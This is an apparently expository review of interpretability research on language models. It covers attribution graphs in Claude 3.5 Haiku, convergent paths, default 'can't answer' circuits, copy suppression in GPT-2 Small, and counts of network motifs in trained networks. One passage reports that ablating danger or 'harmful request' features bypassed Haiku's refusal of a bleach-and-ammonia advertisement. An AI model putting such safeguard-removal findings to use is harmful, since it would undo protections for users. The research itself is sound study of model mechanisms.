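InceptionV1 applies the same weights to every image, so the weight between two features describes their connection on any image. In a language model, the text determines where the attention heads move information from. How strongly one feature affects another therefore varies from prompt to prompt, so researchers often trace these effects one prompt at a time.

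### How an attribution graph is made

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe how they trace one such prediction. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network whose sparse features reproduce the output of the model's blocks of neurons. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to all the layers after it. For a chosen prompt, they swap these features in for the neurons, keep the attention patterns from the original run, and add error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The input to each feature is then a plain sum, and an edge is one term in that sum:

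A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activity of the source feature on this prompt, and w_(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from source to target. An edge of 1.5 means that the source added 1.5 to the target's input. The team then removes nodes and edges that had little influence on the predicted token, and groups similar features by hand into "supernodes". The graph describes the substitute network, so the team checks it against the original model by inhibiting or boosting features there.

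### Convergent paths

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and listed ten recurring kinds of structure. In one of these, convergent paths, a source influences a target along several routes, often of different lengths. For example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with "say a capital" features to raise the probability of "Austin". A direct positive edge also connects Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this is a coherent feed-forward loop in Alon's taxonomy.

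To test the route through Texas in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers inhibited the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then gave "Sacramento" a probability of 97 per cent. Features for Georgia, British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced Atlanta, Victoria, Beijing and Constantinople. The non-US features had to be boosted to eight times their usual activity, compared with twice for the US states.

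This is good evidence for the two-step route, but it provides little evidence about the direct edge that makes the pattern a loop. The Dallas features were still active during the swaps but did not keep "Austin" among the likely outputs, which suggests that the direct edge is weak. However, the inhibited Texas features may have been suppressing "Austin" at the same time. A cleaner test would turn off the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their original level.

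Direct edges also depend partly on the tracing tool. A cross-layer feature can write to many layers at once, so one edge can replace a chain. Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Long-range edges would still exist with separate transcoders because of the residual stream, but they would be less prominent.

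Paths can also converge from different sources. A smaller 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", using one path from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features at the start of either path, the answer changed a lot but the features of the other path changed much less. The paths are therefore fairly separate, and neither is simply a backup for the other.

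The division of labour is clearest in arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one path for the final digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model confidently answer 98 instead of 95, with the correct tens digit but the wrong ones digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain.

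The list also includes default circuits and late features that lower the probability of a likely word, both of which are ways of combining signals. The remaining entries, shown in the table, mostly describe where things happen in a graph.

| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Input, abstract and output features, in that order | Paths start from the token "Dallas" and end at "say Austin" |
| One feature active on many neighbouring tokens | Repeated instances have similar incoming and outgoing edges |
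| Long-range connections | An equals sign directly promotes simple numbers |
| Information stored on punctuation | Candidate rhymes become active at a line break, before the next line starts |
| Attention early in the process | Earlier tokens usually keep only early-layer nodes after pruning |
| Features with several facets | A feature for law in Texas serves simply as "Texas" |
| "Boring" circuits | Many features only register that a prompt is about numbers |

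Experiments directly support the punctuation entry. In a rhyming couplet, researchers could change the final word by steering the features for planned rhymes, but only at the line break. When they injected features for a word of their choice in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

### Default circuits

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises that it can't find a record of any such person. In the graph, "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so not answering is the default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default when a name appears, strengthen this tendency.

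When a question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan directly inhibit the "can't answer" features. They also inhibit them indirectly, by activating "known answer" features that inhibit the "can't answer" features. This is another coherent feed-forward loop by the sign rule, because the direct and indirect effects are both negative.

Without intervention, Haiku began its reply about Batkin with an apology 99.7 per cent of the time. When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the "known answer" features, this fell to about 9 per cent, and "Chess" became the most likely answer. Inhibiting the same features in the Jordan prompt produced words such as "Hypothetical". Boosting the "unknown name" features in that prompt did not cause a refusal, although the graph suggested it would. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, which the team took as a sign they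 had found only part of the mechanism.

The circuit also helped explain an error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper by other people. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the team inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

A similar pattern appears when Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. Features for warning the user are present, but the assistant and refusal features suppress them. Removing the features for the conversation format ended this suppression, and the reply opened with a warning in capital letters.

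A default circuit needs a steady source of activity and one-way inhibition that can override it. Opposite curve detectors in the image model InceptionV1 instead inhibit each other, which favours the detector with more evidence. The closest match to a default circuit in InceptionV1 is the neuron that detects the absence of colour, since any colour can switch it off.

Default circuits are also harder to find than convergent paths. An attribution graph shows only active features, so it omits any feature that another has completely suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues found the "can't answer" circuit by comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person. Without a suitable pair of prompts, a researcher could easily miss such a circuit.

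### Lowering the probability of a likely word

Some features in Haiku's last layers become active just before a particular word and make that word less likely. On the Dallas prompt, one such feature lowers the probability of "Austin" while other features raise it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they do not know the features' exact role, why they are so common, or why they are prominent only in late layers. They report no intervention on these features, so the evidence for this pattern is weaker than for the default circuits.

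Researchers had already found attention heads with a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The usual test is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in which name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output and negative heads reduce the probability of that name.

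In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues (2023) tested whether the negative heads respond to the name movers' output. They replaced the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with activity from sentences in which no name repeats. The two negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with differences of 0.08 and 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1. So these heads focus on "Mary" because an earlier part of the model has already predicted it, which is why McDougall and colleagues call the behaviour copy suppression.

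This is an incoherent feed-forward loop because the name movers raise support for the correct answer directly but lower it through the negative heads. Suppose the name movers add 3 units of support for "Mary" and the negative heads remove 1, leaving 2. Without the name movers, the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so the total falls to 0. The loss is only 2 units, although the name movers contributed 3. This is a form of self-repair, in which later parts of a model partly compensate for damage to earlier ones. Ablating a component in such a loop therefore understates its direct contribution.

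The late features in Haiku may be doing something similar to the negative heads, but the evidence for them is different. McDougall and colleagues traced what activates the negative heads, whereas Lindsey and colleagues identified the Haiku features from when they fire and which tokens they make less likely.

### Patterns among attention heads

Inhibition among attention heads can change which positions a later head attends to. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, "John". A head scores every earlier position and turns the scores into weights that add up to one, with each weight proportional to e raised to the score. If "Mary" and "John" have equal scores, each gets half of the attention that goes to the two names. Lowering the score for "John" by 2 gives "Mary" about 88 per cent and "John" about 12 per cent.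 The name mover then copies mostly "Mary" because its attention has shifted, without any direct inhibition of the word "John".

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Ameisen and colleagues use the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after a second "Aunt". An earlier head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Sally" records that "Aunt" preceded it. When the model reaches the second "Aunt", the induction head uses that record to locate "Sally" and copies it. Both heads are needed, because the earlier head does not copy tokens and the induction head could not locate "Sally" without that record.

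Researchers understood this mechanism in small attention-only models before attribution graphs existed, and attribution graphs explain it less well. In Haiku's graph for the same passage, edges run from "Sally" to "say Sally" and to the output, but they don't show why the model attended to "Sally". The method keeps attention patterns fixed, so it can trace what a head copied but not why the head attended to it. It would miss inhibition heads for the same reason.

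The same limitation affects tasks other than copying. When Haiku is given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it answers "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. A survey of recurring patterns based only on these graphs would miss some of the best-known patterns in language models.

### Merging many cases

The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 detects two cases separately and then merges them. Haiku seems to do the same with many more cases when it classifies requests as harmful. Features for particular subjects, such as assassination or blackmail, feed more general "harmful request" features, which activate features for refusing. The specific features respond mostly to ordinary text like that in the initial training data, while the general ones respond mainly in conversations with the assistant. Lindsey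 and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned the separate kinds of harm first and that later training as an assistant connected them.

Their evidence for the merging comes from weights that apply across prompts. They started with the raw weight V_ij from feature i to feature j and adjusted it for how often the two are active together:

V_ij × average(a_i · a_j) / average(a_j)

This removes interference weights between features that never fire together. But the measure relies heavily on co-occurrence, and Ameisen and colleagues found that it gave some tiny weights high scores. A feature for blackmail could rank highly partly because it often appears alongside harmful requests.

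The bleach-and-ammonia example tests one branch of the pattern. Removing the features for the danger of the mixture also suppressed the refusal features, and the model complied. Removing the "harmful request" features instead prevented an immediate refusal, but the model still represented the danger and wrote something like a safety notice. A test of the whole pattern would activate the features for each kind of harm separately and check that each is enough to cause a refusal. It is also unclear whether all the cases merge into one feature. The refusal features form several loose groups, and the team leaves open how narrow the bottleneck is.

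Addition provides a cleaner example of merging, with a reason for handling the cases separately. A "say a number ending in 5" feature in Haiku receives input from separate features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Ameisen and colleagues show why a single step would not be enough. A feature adds up its inputs before applying a threshold, so its input for two digits a and b has the form u(a) + v(b), plus a constant. It follows that

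input(6, 9) + input(7, 8) = input(6, 8) + input(7, 9)

Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each digit and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. If it fires for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, it must also fire for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums do not end in 5, because both pairs of sums contain the same four contributions. The intermediate features avoid this by detecting particular combinations of digits first.

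The 6 + 9 feature also works outside written sums. In one academic citation, the volume number ended in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9, so the publication year had to end in 5. When the team replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This intervention shows more directly than the harm experiments that the case feature determines the merged result.

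### Families of features in language models

Haiku's handling of languages resembles equivariance. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts largely shared the features for "small" and for finding an opposite, while other features, such as those for an opening quotation mark in a given language, had a counterpart in each language. In the equation f(g·x) = g·f(x), the g on the left would translate the prompt, and the g on the right would swap the language-specific features for their counterparts and leave the shared ones unchanged. Line detectors in InceptionV1 show a similar mix, since they distinguish orientations but ignore hue.

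Three interventions support this description. Replacing the opposite features with synonym features from an English prompt produced a suitable synonym in all three languages. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The symmetry between languages is only approximate. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The shared features also tend to have stronger direct connections to English words.

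Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the addition features are equivariant. In an equivariant family, adding 1 to a number would move activity from each feature to the next. Final digits return to 0 after 9, much as a curve returns to its starting orientation after a full turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found repeating components of this sort in how models represent numbers. But Ameisen and colleagues also found features for sums that begin with particular digits, and these features do not fit a repeating pattern.

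In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires the model to track the number of characters in the current line. They found ten features that respond to different, overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and compared them to curve detectors. The average activity for each count from 1 to 150 lies along a single twisting curve, a manifold on which nearby points represent nearby counts. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation.

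To test whether the model uses this curve, they removed the dimensions containing it, which greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. They then replaced the average activity for the current count with that for another count:

new activity = old activity − average for the old count + average for the new count

Doing this in just the six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

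The model also has to compare the current count with the line's width, and Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve to line up with the other at a certain offset. If both curves were circles, with the width at angle θ_w and the count at θ_c, a head with offset δ would give the score

cos(θ_w − θ_c − δ)

This is highest when the gap equals δ, however long the line is. The weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors have the same kind of symmetry, because they depend on the difference between two orientations. In the language model, the symmetry is only approximate, because the real curve is not a circle, the features respond to wider ranges at higher counts, and a line has a beginning.

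As with the curve detectors, the number of features in a family may reflect the method. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on points from a single circle could divide it among dozens of features before adding more stopped helping. Gurnee and colleagues found similar counting features in dictionaries of different sizes, though some features split, so the division is not completely arbitrary.

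*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds curved representations of quantities other than character counts. It shows that moving along them changes a model's output smoothly, for instance when the model describes a temperature. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, under certain assumptions, the angles between representations encode distances along such a curve. Researchers might therefore be able to identify a family from its geometry instead of from their own labels.

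### AND, OR and additive gates

The arrows into a feature do not show whether it needs all of its inputs or just one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort connections by this property in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, using two opposite interventions. Both need a clean prompt and a corrupted one, which might differ only enough to change the correct answer. Noising means running the clean prompt and replacing part of the model's activity with activity from the corrupted prompt. Denoising means running the corrupted prompt and restoring part of the clean activity.

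Suppose B receives two inputs, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Gate | B with both inputs clean | B with one clean | B with neither clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Noising one input moves B from the first column of values to the middle one, which changes the result for AND and additive gates but not for OR gates. Denoising one input moves B from the last column to the middle one, which changes the result for OR and additive gates but not for AND gates. A connection therefore belongs to an AND gate if it matters only under noising, to an OR gate if it matters only under denoising, and to an additive gate if it matters under both.

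Chen and colleagues found that OR gates usually join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths that supply different functions, all of them necessary. Most methods for finding circuits use noising and look for the smallest set of connections that reproduces a behaviour. One path into an OR gate is enough to reproduce it, so these methods drop the others. Published circuits could therefore omit redundant convergent paths even if they are common in the model.

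The labels depend on how large a change must be to count as an effect. The earlier example of an OR neuron, which subtracts 0.5 from the sum of its inputs, outputs 1.5 with both inputs, 0.5 with one and 0 with neither. Noising one input changes the output by 1, and denoising one changes it by 0.5. If only changes above 0.7 count, only noising detects the connection, which is therefore labelled AND even though either input alone can activate the neuron. To address this, Chen and colleagues propose a score for checking whether the two interventions use comparable scales.

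Their scheme also has no separate category for inhibition. An input that overrides a default can look like an ordinary AND input if it is silent in its clean state, because B is then active only when the default is on and the override is off. The gate labels therefore supplement the signs of the connections but can't replace them.

### Selected prompts and missing edges

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They present these as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but don't claim the mechanisms are typical. Their list of common structures has no counts or record of failed searches, so readers can't tell from it how often convergent paths or default circuits occur. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, researchers from several organisations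 have replicated and extended the method, so it is at least less dependent on one team.

Each graph explains one output token on one prompt, and the team had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens. Graphs are hard to compare because a concept can split into many narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had more specific features. Two graphs could therefore contain the same pattern without sharing any features.

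Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and the simplified diagrams show only a small part of it. Some of the missing influence comes from error nodes, which have no interpretation and no incoming edges. Interventions usually provide only a coarse check, because the team tends to change whole groups of features and choose the layers where the effect is largest. In a broader test, the influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were much less accurate many layers downstream.

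Grouping features by hand also affects which patterns appear. If a researcher merges three Texas features into one box, any edges among them disappear, and three loops from Dallas to Austin become one. The simplified diagrams are useful for explaining a prediction, but the number of loops in them depends partly on how the researcher grouped the features.

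## Counting subgraphs in trained networks

Researchers found the convergent paths and default circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying graphs one at a time, which doesn't show how common such structures are. Alon's method would measure how common they are, because a program can count patterns in any graph. But the designers of a neural network decide which neurons can connect, and that choice determines much of the count before training begins.

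### What the architecture allows

In the simplest kind of network, each layer feeds only the next one, so there are no cycles. There are also no feed-forward loops, in which A feeds B and both feed C, because the arrow from A to C would have to skip B's layer. Of the 13 patterns three connected nodes can form, only three remain: a chain, two nodes feeding a third, and one node feeding two others. Of the 199 four-node patterns, ten remain. Eight are trees, which have no closed ring even if you ignore the directions of the arrows, and the other two are the bi-fan and the bi-parallel.

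*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes a transformer's computation as a directed graph without cycles, in which the nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons and the edges run through the residual stream. Before pruning, any three components at different stages form a feed-forward loop. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by a block of neurons, so its 156 components form 503,932 feed-forward loops regardless of what the model has learned.

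Pruning the weak edges removes most of the feed-forward loops, but the order of the layers still affects the comparison with chance. If edges pointed in random directions, one triangle in four would be a cycle, but in a transformer every edge points forward, so every triangle is a feed-forward loop.

Keeping a random tenth of the 11,298 possible edges in GPT-2 Small leaves about 504 feed-forward loops on average and no cycles. Placing the same number of edges between randomly chosen components, in either direction, would produce about 380 loops and 127 cycles. Compared with this null model, the pruned graph has too many loops and too few cycles, even though its edges were chosen at random. Preserving each component's number of incoming and outgoing edges would reduce the discrepancy, but the null model must also preserve the order of the layers to remove it.

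### Motifs before training

Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, counted patterns of four and five neurons in small layered networks. They used three designs, each with 31 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 to 30 neurons, and four outputs. The networks learned to sort artificial examples into four classes. In one dataset, the 31 features formed a tree, with each value depending on the one above it. In the other, the features fell into four independent groups, and the class depended on which group was active. All the networks soon reached perfect accuracy on their training data.

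Zambra and colleagues then discarded the weights close to zero, which were the majority, and ran a standard motif-counting program on the rest. They repeated this for three ways of choosing the random starting weights, and also counted the motifs before training.

The four-node profiles looked similar across the starting schemes and datasets. Some of the prominent patterns are also common in the signalling networks of cells, and the group suggested that both kinds of network might process information in similar ways. But under two of the schemes, orthogonal and Xavier initialisation, the networks had a pronounced profile before training, and training changed it little. Under the third scheme, which draws every weight from the same bell curve, the profile was flatter at first and changed more.

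A profile that exists before training must come from the architecture, the starting scheme, the cut-off for small weights or the null model. One likely cause is that Xavier initialisation gives different layers different spreads of weights. The variance is

σ² = k / (n_in + n_out)

where k is a constant and n_in and n_out are the numbers of connections into and out of the layer. In the network with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 neurons, the sums are 51, 30 and 14, so weights near the output vary almost twice as much as weights near the input. Suppose one cut-off applies to the whole network, at one standard deviation for the last set of weights. It keeps about 32 per cent of that set and only 6 per cent of the first. The graph is then much denser near the output, and a null model that ignores this difference could mistake it for a motif. Orthogonal initialisation also gives this network larger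 weights near the output.

Zambra and colleagues attributed the sharper profiles to the larger starting weights overall. That seems less likely, because their cut-off depends on the spread of the weights. They fitted a bell curve to the weights and dropped those where the curve was higher than a fraction c of its peak, which for a mean near zero amounts to dropping weights with

|w| < σ √(2 ln(1/c))

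Doubling every weight would also double σ, so the group would keep the same weights. The weights' overall size could still matter later, when the group sorted the ones it kept into strong and mild.

The null model is another possible source of the profile. The main text calls the randomised networks random replicas but does not specify whether their arrows must still run from one layer to the next. Ordinary swapping would break that rule, because exchanging the targets of an arrow from layer 1 to layer 2 and an arrow from layer 2 to layer 3 produces one arrow that skips a layer and another that stays inside layer 2. Such replicas would contain shapes that cannot occur in the real network, which would distort the expected numbers of the ten shapes that can. Zambra and colleagues acknowledged that the layered design might have produced some of their motifs.

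The change in a profile during training is better evidence than the profile itself, because training doesn't change the architecture. For five-node patterns, the changes differed between datasets and initialization schemes, but the group could not tell whether this reflected what the networks had learned or noise in training. They also trained a network with three hidden layers on images of handwritten digits and found matching four-node motifs. The match could mean that these motifs are useful for many tasks, or that layered networks have them regardless of the task.

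### Uneven connections in pruned networks

Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025) made the largest of these counts in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*. They trained 350 networks on a simulation of a hawkmoth in flight. Given the insect's state at the start of a short movement and its position at the end, each network had to predict the insect's final velocities and the forces that produced the movement. Each network had four hidden layers, of 400, 400, 400 and 16 neurons, but started with different random weights.

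Zahn and colleagues then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the networks. This is a way to decide which connections matter, since a network that still performs well evidently didn't need the ones removed. At 98 per cent sparsity, about 6,600 of the original 330,512 weights remained. The researchers counted how often eight patterns occurred in each network and compared the counts with those from 1,000 random networks that had the same number of neurons and connections in each layer.

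| Pattern | Compared with the random networks |
|---|---|
| Chain of three neurons | Rarer |
| Chain of four neurons | Rarer |
| Two neurons converging on one | More common |
| Three neurons converging on one | More common |
| One neuron diverging to two | More common |
| One neuron diverging to three | More common |
| Bi-fan | More common |
| Bi-parallel | More common |

The average Z-scores were all above about 10 or below about −10, and the 350 networks had similar profiles. The wiring is therefore far from random. However, the null model preserves the number of connections of each layer but not of each neuron, so some of the effect could come from a few neurons having many connections.

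Suppose 3,200 connections lead into a layer of 400 neurons. If each neuron receives eight, the number of pairs of connections that converge on the same neuron is 400 × 28 = 11,200. If half the neurons receive 16 each and the rest none, it is 200 × 120 = 24,000. Pruning by weight size could easily produce this kind of imbalance, because a neuron with a useful role may keep many large weights while its neighbours lose nearly all of theirs.

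In fact, five of the eight counts depend on nothing else. A neuron with r surviving inputs and k surviving outputs contributes

- r(r − 1)/2 converging pairs
- k(k − 1)/2 diverging pairs
- rk chains of three neurons

The counts of converging and diverging triples follow in the same way. A null model like the one Milo and colleagues used in 2002 keeps r and k fixed for every neuron, so the random networks would have the same five counts as the real one. Only the four-neuron chain, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel could still be motifs.

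The real networks have fewer three-neuron chains than random networks with the same layer totals because, overall, neurons that kept many inputs tended to keep few outputs, and vice versa. In the random networks, a neuron's number of inputs is unrelated to its number of outputs, so the expected number of chains through a layer is the number of neurons times the average number of inputs times the average number of outputs. The shortage therefore reflects the connections of individual neurons and is little evidence of how groups of three are wired.

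Two of the raw counts also look wrong. For one network at 98 per cent sparsity, Zahn and colleagues give 64,249 converging pairs and 64,182 converging triples. A network with about 6,600 connections and that many converging pairs must have at least 390,000 converging triples, however the connections are arranged. Either a count is misprinted or the program counted something other than what the published formula describes.

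Zahn and colleagues wanted to know whether a motif profile is characteristic of the task. The 350 networks had similar profiles, but they also had the same task, layer sizes and pruning rule, any of which could explain the similarity. Isolating the effect of the task would require training networks of the same shape on another task. The group suggested comparing their results with randomly pruned networks, which would at least show how much of the profile comes from pruning by size.

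They also noticed that the Z-score for three-neuron chains stopped falling at about 88 per cent sparsity, and concluded that the network needs a minimum number of chains to work. This design makes some minimum unavoidable, because every path from an input to an output passes through four hidden layers and so contains several chains.

### Building the loops in

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested what feed-forward loops do in a neural network by choosing the wiring themselves. In *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*, they analysed 882,000 three-node motifs and then ran 97,240 training experiments on networks with fixed wiring. They mainly compared coherent and incoherent loops.

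The idea came from neuroevolution, in which an algorithm changes a network's wiring as well as its weights. The team was examining a network that had learned a balancing task, according to *Bio-inspired network structures for next-generation AI*, an account from KAUST, the Saudi university where the project was based. Zhang, in *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks*, recalls that some evolved networks learned faster and tolerated noise better, and that these differences seemed related to their wiring. But the team had little control over which motifs appeared in evolved networks, so they built a large collection of isolated motifs instead. As a control they used the collider, in which two inputs act on one output without acting on each other. Adding an arrow between the inputs turns it into a feed-forward loop.

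In these experiments, incoherent loops could represent a wider range of functions and were more numerically stable. Networks dominated by coherent loops learned the steepest parts of a problem first. Networks dominated by incoherent loops did not, and they were more robust to noise during and after training. The same advantage appeared in tasks ranging from standard reinforcement learning problems to medical applications.

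This may be partly because A's effects on C through the two paths add up in a coherent loop but partly cancel in an incoherent one, so a small disturbance in A changes C less in the incoherent loop. An incoherent loop would therefore pass on less noise even if its shape had no other advantage, so it would be useful to compare loops with the same overall sensitivity.

The wider range of functions is a more definite difference. Take an incoherent loop with

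B = ReLU(A − 1), C = ReLU(A − 2B)

As A increases from zero, C rises to 1 and then falls, reaching zero again when A is 2. C therefore responds to a middle range of A. A single neuron can't do this. Neither can a coherent loop of such neurons, because a rise in A never pushes C in opposite directions along the loop's two paths.

Strictly layered networks can still compute this function. An extra neuron in B's layer can copy A, and C can take the copy as input, which turns the loop into a bi-parallel. Such a network would have a feed-forward loop count of zero, although it performs the same computation.

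*Functional building blocks of neural networks* (2026) extends the approach to all 13 three-node patterns, including cycles, which recurrent networks can contain. The researchers sorted the patterns into a three-level hierarchy by their dynamics and found that the proportion of patterns at each level strongly affected the network's collective behaviour. Recurrent networks built with selected mixtures of patterns could be more robust or more flexible.

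These two projects give better evidence about function than the counts do, because the researchers changed the wiring and observed the result. They do not show that ordinary training favours the useful patterns, since incoherent loops could improve a network even if training rarely produces them.

### Counting in attribution graphs

The same problems apply to attribution graphs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses these graphs to study errors by language models that look up documents before answering. The nodes include activations inside the model and tokens from the question, the retrieved text and the answer. The researchers describe each graph with several overall statistics, including its density, longest path and the ratios between types of triad (groups of three nodes).

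Such ratios might help identify failures, but they don't show that any type of triad is a motif. If edges are placed at random, doubling the density multiplies the expected number of feed-forward loops by eight and the number of three-node chains by four. A denser graph therefore has a higher ratio of loops to chains even if its organisation is otherwise unchanged.

The tracing tool also affects the count. Anthropic's researchers found seven Copenhagen features in a row. If each feature also fed all the later ones directly, the seven would form 35 feed-forward loops. After the cross-layer transcoder merged them into a single layer, there would be no loops among them.

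The edges are also unlikely to be spread evenly. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the effects of silencing each of 4,065 features in one layer of a network trained on data from individual cells. Each feature affected an average of 343 features in three later layers, but eight affected none and one affected 2,138, about six times the average. That feature has 39 times as many pairs of targets as a feature with the average number of targets, and each pair could complete a feed-forward loop.

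A suitable null model for attribution graphs would therefore preserve each node's number of connections and the order of the layers. It would also have to respect the order of the text, because a shuffle that ignored it would create connections from later tokens to earlier ones, which these models cannot have.

### Declaring the graph and the comparison

The 2026 workshop paper *A Path Already Walked* proposes rules for borrowing such methods from neuroscience, where researchers have argued about null models for two decades. Under these rules, anyone who makes a claim about a transformer's graph should state what the nodes are, how effects become edges, which prompts define the graph, what the null model preserves, and which behaviour the graph is supposed to predict. The null model should preserve the relevant architecture, the density, each node's number of connections and the order of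 the layers. The paper reports no experiments of its own.

Its rules suit transformers best, but most of them can be applied to the other studies too.

| Study | Nodes and edges | Comparison | Behaviour studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambra and colleagues | Neurons, and weights beyond a cut-off | Random replicas, layer rule not specified | Speed of learning |
| Zahn and colleagues | Neurons, and weights that survive pruning | Random networks with the same layer totals | None beyond the training task |
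| Zhang and colleagues | Wiring chosen by the researchers | Colliders | Learning and resistance to noise |
| *Functional building blocks of neural networks* | Wiring chosen by the researchers | Different mixtures of motifs | Robustness and flexibility |
| *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* | Tokens and activations, and attribution strengths | Triad ratios | Retrieval failures |

The first four do not need to specify prompts, because their graphs come from wiring that is the same for every input. The two counts of trained networks specify their nodes and edges well enough, but neither uses the recommended null model or tests whether the motifs predict anything about an individual network. Zambra and colleagues observed that networks with sharper starting profiles learned faster, but the starting schemes also differ in other ways that affect learning, so the motifs may not have contributed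 to the faster learning.

The method for turning effects into edges matters a great deal. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026), Deng and Jin connect features that tend to be active together. They took 16,384 features from each layer of two small Gemma models, measured their joint activity over a million tokens, and built a separate graph for each layer. Both models had the same four large-scale properties as networks in the cerebral cortex, including hubs and distinct communities, at similar values.

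These graphs can't contain feed-forward loops, because joint activity has no direction. An edge may also connect two features that never affect each other but respond to the same thing in the text. Triangles in such a graph need a different explanation as well. If the edges are correlations, and A and B have a correlation of 0.8, as do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least

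0.8 × 0.8 − √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.28

If two edges of a triangle are strong, the third therefore tends to be strong too, so triangles will look surprisingly common against a null model that shuffles edges freely. Deng and Jin were studying large-scale organisation rather than motifs, so this is not a criticism of their results. But counting triangles in their graphs would measure something quite different from counting loops in an attribution graph.

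The proposed rules also have a gap in how they handle signs. *A Path Already Walked* asks researchers to convert positive and negative effects into strengths, or to put them in separate graphs. Converting them into strengths erases the difference between coherent and incoherent feed-forward loops. Using separate graphs breaks up any loop that contains both signs, leaving only the all-positive and all-negative types out of eight. A study of these loops would have to keep the signs on the edges of a single graph, as the 2026 study of the worm's neurons did.

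The paper's most useful requirement is a prediction that could fail. For motifs, it suggests testing whether models fine-tuned for different behaviours have different Z-score profiles, and dropping the idea if the differences disappear under a better null model. Its worked example, which uses attention heads, also requires a graph statistic to predict the results of new interventions better than a simple count of components does. A similar test for attribution graphs would use the feed-forward loops on one set of prompts to predict which ablations change the answer on another, and check whether the loops predict this better than the strengths of individual edges do.

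## Where motifs come from

A pattern can be common in a network because it is useful, or because of the way the network grew. A high Z-score does not distinguish between these, since it only rules out random wiring. The difference matters to anyone who wants to infer function from frequency. By Bayes' rule, finding an excess changes the odds that a pattern is useful as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(excess if useful) / P(excess if not useful)

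If only selection can produce an excess, a common pattern is almost certainly useful. If useless patterns show an excess half as often as useful ones do, even a Z-score of 10 can only double the odds that a pattern is useful.

### Selection and its rivals

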